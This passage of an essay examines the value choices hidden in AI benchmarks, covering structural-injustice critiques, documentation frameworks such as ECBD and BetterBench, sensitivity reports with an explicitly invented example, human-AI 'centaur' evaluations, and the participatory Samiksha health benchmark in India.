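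The philosopher Maeve McKeown calls a structural injustice avoidable if powerful people or organizations could change it but don't. Branford and Kraft think the large AI companies are organizations of this kind.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A few wealthy, mostly Western institutions create many of the most popular benchmarks | Studies of who wrote the benchmarks and what they contain |
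| Researchers and developers adapt their work to these benchmarks | Histories and individual cases |
| Smaller laboratories and under-represented users are worse off as a result | Mostly reasoning about incentives |
| Their disadvantages amount to oppression | Young's theory |
| The injustice is avoidable, so powerful companies bear more responsibility for ending it | McKeown's theory, and the claim that companies could change the system |

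The third step needs more evidence than Branford and Kraft provide. Language models would probably be worse at Yoruba than at English even without benchmarks, because there is far less Yoruba text to train them on. Researchers could find out how much benchmarks add to this gap by checking whether models improve faster in languages that get a well-known test than in similar languages that don't.

More data wouldn't settle the fourth step, because someone could accept every fact in the argument and still think "oppression" is the wrong word for the situation of a well-paid computer scientist who has to use an unsuitable test. Branford and Kraft admit that Young's definition of powerlessness should exclude such researchers because they are professionals. They extend the idea to them because they have so little influence over how others judge their work. The extension draws attention to a real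 problem, but it also puts a career setback in the same category as much worse treatment.

Young's theory applies more easily to the people who write and label test questions. Branford and Kraft cite research on these workers' low and unstable pay, their isolation and the psychological distress that some of the work causes. Companies also give them strict instructions, so their labels tend to reflect the client's judgement more than their own. Treating workers this way would be wrong whatever a benchmark measured. Young's theory explains how this treatment can continue when most of the researchers who use the labels mean no harm.

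The last step depends on what companies could do. A company that alone stopped reporting a popular benchmark might lose customers to rivals that still reported it, so it has less freedom than McKeown's idea may suggest. But it could easily publish results for more languages or tell question writers who is paying for their work. Branford and Kraft say that change will also require collective action.

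They also claim that benchmarking harms AI research itself by hiding other ideas of what progress could be. This claim is the hardest to test because it concerns research that nobody did.

### Contests that outsiders can win

A defender of benchmarks can answer that public contests are one of the few ways for outsiders to beat an established group. AlexNet is the best example. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, recalled that most computer vision researchers had abandoned neural networks before 2012. Three people at the University of Toronto changed their minds with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. If senior researchers had decided by discussion which approach was most promising, the Toronto team might have waited much longer for recognition.

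The Netflix Prize was open to anyone, and people from 186 countries took part. Researchers from AT&T led the winning team, but it included two engineers from Quebec with no background in the field. Porter's argument helps explain why contests can be fairer than expert opinion. An unknown laboratory can't rely on its reputation as a famous one can, so it needs a result that sceptics can check.

Benchmarks have also helped the field as a whole, as Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, so critics need to compare them with realistic alternatives such as peer review and private judgement. These also favour elite institutions, and they leave outsiders less evidence to challenge.

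This is a strong defence of open contests, but it applies less well to today's most advanced models. According to figures cited by Eriksson and colleagues, industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A student with two graphics cards can still enter a contest for small models, but can't train a rival to the leading ones.

Contests also help outsiders only if they accept the contest's choice of problem. The Toronto team wanted to recognize pictures, as its rivals did, and had a better way to do it. A team that builds an excellent speech recognizer for Yoruba can't beat anyone with it on an English test. The team first has to persuade other researchers, by some means other than a high score, that Yoruba is worth testing.

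## How can evaluators disclose these choices or make them differently?

The simplest response to hidden value choices is for evaluators to write down their reasons. If the designers of English tests had explained why they chose English, for example, researchers who want Yoruba tested could dispute those reasons. Evaluators can also publish results under several different choices, test something else, or let the people affected help decide.

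### Writing the choices down

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing, for AI benchmarks. The designer of a benchmark first states who will use the results and for what, then works through five parts of the test: the capabilities it should measure, the pool of questions, the way each model receives them, the selection of questions for the actual test, and the scoring. For each part, the designer describes the choice, justifies it and gives evidence for the justification.

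Suppose the housing office's answer key marks every broken heater as routine. The analyst describes this rule and justifies it by saying that most tenants have another source of heat. If the analyst then looks for evidence and finds that most flats have only one heater, the analyst needs to find a better reason for the rule or change it.

Liu and colleagues turned the method into a worksheet of 20 questions and completed it for three language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. They found poorly defined capabilities and many choices without justification or evidence. The worksheet can expose gaps in a finished benchmark, but the case studies don't show that designers who use it build better ones.

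In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues turned similar advice into a scoring system. After interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, they drew up 46 criteria and scored 24 benchmarks on each, from 0 to 15. One criterion is whether designers document their normative assumptions. The widely used exam MMLU had the lowest average, 5.5, and GPQA averaged 11.0. Developers had reported results on both without mentioning any difference in quality. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the designers neither ran a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty.

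BetterBench's own scores also depend on value choices. Its criteria have equal weight, so a badge showing that the benchmark's code passed its latest automatic checks counts as much as an estimate of uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that designers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria, and warn that others, such as involving experts, are harder to meet for institutions with less money and fewer connections. They don't judge whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

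Bean and colleagues follow their review with eight recommendations and a checklist. They want designers to publish the completed checklist and explain every item they skipped. If people rate the answers, designers should describe those people and consider how their ratings vary. When six of ten raters call an answer harmful and the benchmark records only "harmful", readers can't tell that the other four raters did not.

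*Measuring the Machine* applies this idea to whole countries. Its method has evaluators state their own outlook, and its benchmark compares a model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey. On a question about having gay neighbours, an early Google model was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. The evaluator can report this without deciding which country is right, although someone still had to choose the questions.

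Documenting a choice takes fairly little work, but it can leave a bad choice unchanged. The housing office could disclose that it counts a missed gas leak the same as a wasted visit, and its tenants would be no safer. Disclosure works best when readers can object or go elsewhere, but a tenant usually can't pick another housing office.

### Showing which conclusions change

A sensitivity report presents results under several reasonable choices and identifies which conclusions depend on the choice. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) recommends making these reports routine in speech research, so that every benchmark result comes with results for different voices, prompts and task formats.

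Some evaluators already publish parts of such a report. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on professional work and varied both the AI judge and the software around each model. Using a stronger judge changed scores by at most 0.7 points, but changing the software could reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 38.9 to 36.7 when each ran in its own maker's tool, but lost by 33.1 to 36.6 when both ran in the same tool, OpenClaw. Li and colleagues also report the cost of a full run. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 45.9, and cost $210, while GPT-5.5 scored 42.7 and cost $44.

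Sensitivity checks can also show that a worry is unfounded. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) added between 43 and 81 entries from a single developer to test whether they would distort a combined ranking of models. The order of the original models hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.9999 between the old and new rankings.

In *Beyond Arrow*, majority comparisons across several metrics gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Consistency was less common when the metrics included efficiency, so designers who add efficiency to a benchmark have more reason to check whether the ranking is consistent.

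Here is a short report for CouncilMinutes, an invented benchmark with invented results.

> CouncilMinutes tests whether an AI system can turn a recording of a council meeting into minutes that a clerk could publish. It uses 1,000 past meetings, 800 in English and 200 in Welsh, the council's usual mix. In the main result, a draft succeeds if a clerk can correct it within five minutes. Three clerks and two Welsh-speaking residents chose this standard and the alternatives before anyone ran a model. The council paid for the test.

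| Setting | Model X | Model Y | Current software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 79% | 77% | 52% |
| No corrections allowed | 45% | 41% | 20% |
| Up to 15 minutes of corrections | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| English and Welsh count equally | 70% | 76% | 40% |
| Price of the system per meeting | $0.60 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Price plus $30 for rewriting each failed draft | $6.90 | $7.10 | $15.40 |

> Both models beat the current software in every row. Model X's lead in the main result could be due to chance. Model Y leads if Welsh meetings count for more than about 27% of the score, and it is cheaper overall if a rewrite costs less than $20.

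A council in a mainly English-speaking town and one in a mainly Welsh-speaking county could both use this report, and the evaluators wouldn't have to decide how much Welsh matters. Most of the rows also take little work to produce because they reuse the same drafts, though running every model in several tools would take far more.

But evaluators can vary only the choices they think of. Nobody in this example asked whether residents could understand the minutes, so the report has no row for it.

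### Testing people and AI together

No reweighting can turn a test of AI working alone into a test of how well it helps someone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, therefore propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system do a task together. Evaluators choose the people, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. The project's website, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, summarizes the results as

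Y = f(K, L)

where *K* is the amount of computing, *L* is the minutes of human time and *Y* is how well the team performs. Setting *K* to zero gives the result for the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the result for the AI alone.

If a person alone scores 60, the AI alone scores 70 and the two together score 75, the AI improves the person's result by 15 points and the person improves the AI's by five. The proposal prioritizes what people can achieve with AI over what AI can achieve without them. But an employer could conclude from the same scores that a five-point improvement doesn't justify paying the person.

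Some evidence suggests that doing a task and helping with it are different abilities. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had models either complete seven work tasks or write advice for a weaker model that would complete them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best wasn't the best at advising. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any model. However, the worker and the judges were all AI models, so the study doesn't show which model would help a person most.

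One programming benchmark tested people as well as models. According to Paper Notes' *CentaurEval*, models alone passed 0.67% of the tests, people alone 18.89%, and people working with AI 31.11%. Its designers chose tasks that require collaboration, so the gain from working together may be smaller in ordinary programming.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to measure more than the finished work, including what the person working with the AI learns, how much mental effort the work takes, whether the person feels in control, and how well the team recovers from misunderstandings. They cite a study of creative work in which comments from AI helped non-experts get closer to expert quality, but experts did worse when AI wrote the draft because they stuck too closely to it.

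Suites such as HELM already report the accuracy of AI alone alongside qualities such as fairness and efficiency. This lets readers decide how much each quality matters, which is useful because the qualities can conflict. For example, *UpBench* (2025), which discusses centaur evaluations as a model for testing AI on paid work, cites research showing that letting people give a system feedback could lower their trust in it even as its accuracy improved.

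Some effects appear only after people have used AI for a while. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) distinguish three ways of working with it. People who experimented with AI throughout a task kept their professional skills and learned to use AI well. Selective users deepened their professional skills, and people who handed over the whole task gained neither kind of skill. A firm that will need experienced staff in ten years should take this difference into account, though a firm that cares only about this month's reports could ignore it.

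Evaluators can also ask users what they wanted. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a browser extension that lets people record their goals for using a chatbot and judge whether it met them. This replaces a designer's aims with the users' own, though users can misjudge the results. For example, the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

JobBench still tests AI working alone, but it selects tasks based on what workers want to delegate. Li and colleagues asked more than 1,500 workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted to hand each of their duties to AI. They kept occupations and duties that scored above 3. For reporters, this led to a task about checking facts across many sources, whereas GDPval has one about editing an article from material someone else has collected.

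This puts workers' wishes ahead of market value, but market value still counts because Li and colleagues also ranked the occupations by total wages. Workers' wishes can also conflict with other people's. A receptionist may want AI to take phone calls that patients would rather have a person answer. Li and colleagues say they aim to help workers rather than replace them, and they advise against using the benchmark to decide whether AI can replace workers.

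### Letting affected people choose

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in India between June and August 2025 that involved the public at several stages of creating a health benchmark. The benchmark, called Samiksha, is in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers asked five civil-society organizations what people want to know and what makes a good answer, then paid 15 native speakers to write 810 questions. One writer had heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked whether it was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

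A group of 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers of three AI models. They ranked Qwen3 first overall, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, ranked Sarvam-M first. The choice of judge therefore affected which model won, although every judge put Llama 3.1 last.

The AI judges' scores for individual answers had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. Two AI judges can therefore agree with each other and still disagree with people, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks whose designers check one AI judge against another, as Li and colleagues did for JobBench. The risk is lower for JobBench because most of its criteria are about facts and calculations.

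The 15 question writers weren't typical of the Indian public. They were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education, and all regularly used chatbots. One of the topics was caring for older relatives, but no older person wrote a question. The organizations knew more about poor and rural communities but were unpaid and could spare only a few hours. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organizations as the project grows.

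The organizations also disagreed with one another. One favoured reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, and another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones. The researchers combined this advice into four broad criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Nearly everyone can accept these criteria, but each grader must still decide whether a reassuring answer is more helpful than a blunt one.

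The researchers also kept control of the format. The organizations had stressed that a good chatbot should first ask for missing details, but the test allowed only one reply, and none of the four criteria specifically rewards asking a question.

When people disagree about what makes a good answer, evaluators can report a separate score for each group. Suppose 60 of 100 people want long answers and 40 want short ones. A majority vote would produce a benchmark that suits the 60, and averaging their preferences might produce one that suits nobody. With separate scores, a clinic could use the one that fits its patients. Separate scores don't settle a decision that everyone must share, such as whether a health ministry should offer the chatbot at all. People then need to agree on a procedure, such as a vote, or a veto for those who could suffer the worst harm, and choosing the procedure is also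 a value choice.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) offers some evidence that public involvement improves a benchmark. Community members contributed knowledge that researchers could hardly have got from reference photographs or automated methods. Hamna and colleagues didn't build a second benchmark without public involvement for comparison, so their trial can't show how much that involvement helped. They also conclude that their approach isn't feasible for the thousands of communities a large AI company serves.

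Public involvement also suits some choices better than others. Samiksha's graders were confident about judging clarity but found accuracy difficult to judge. Patients can judge whether a medical answer is useful to them, but a doctor should check any dose it recommends.

### Too many numbers and too little time

Publishing more numbers makes it easier to report them selectively. A benchmark with three success thresholds, four sets of weights and three cost assumptions has 36 possible results, and a developer can advertise the most flattering one. Evaluators can limit this by deciding before the test which result will be the main one and which alternatives to include, then publishing all of them. A developer could still quote the result it likes best, but critics could see the other 35. This wouldn't reveal tests that the developer ran but never published.

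Buyers and regulators also often want a single figure, for good reasons. A town clerk may have an hour to choose a system, and a regulator must eventually approve or reject a model. For the clerk, the main result of the CouncilMinutes report and the sentence about Welsh can be enough. The regulator needs one rule for its decision, but it can choose its own weights and threshold instead of accepting the benchmark's. That requires staff who understand the test, which is a burden for a small agency.

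Keeping pace with new models is a harder problem, because developers can release several in the time it takes to recruit people for one study. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap automatic tests for basic screening, simulated users for quick studies of how people and AI collaborate, and real participants for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably show less fatigue, emotion and variety than real people.

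Evaluators don't have to repeat the slowest decisions for every model. Samiksha's questions and criteria took months to develop, but evaluators can reuse them next year. At the project's rate of 20 rupees per answer, paying one person to rate a new model's answers to all 810 questions would cost 16,200 rupees (less than $200), plus the cost of training and supervision.

Hamna and colleagues still think that human grading would be too slow and expensive for tens of thousands of answers. They suggest having AI judges do the initial ranking and people check the most important or risky cases. In their results, the AI ranking would have correctly put Llama 3.1 last, but a clinic choosing between Qwen3 and Sarvam-M would still have needed to ask people.
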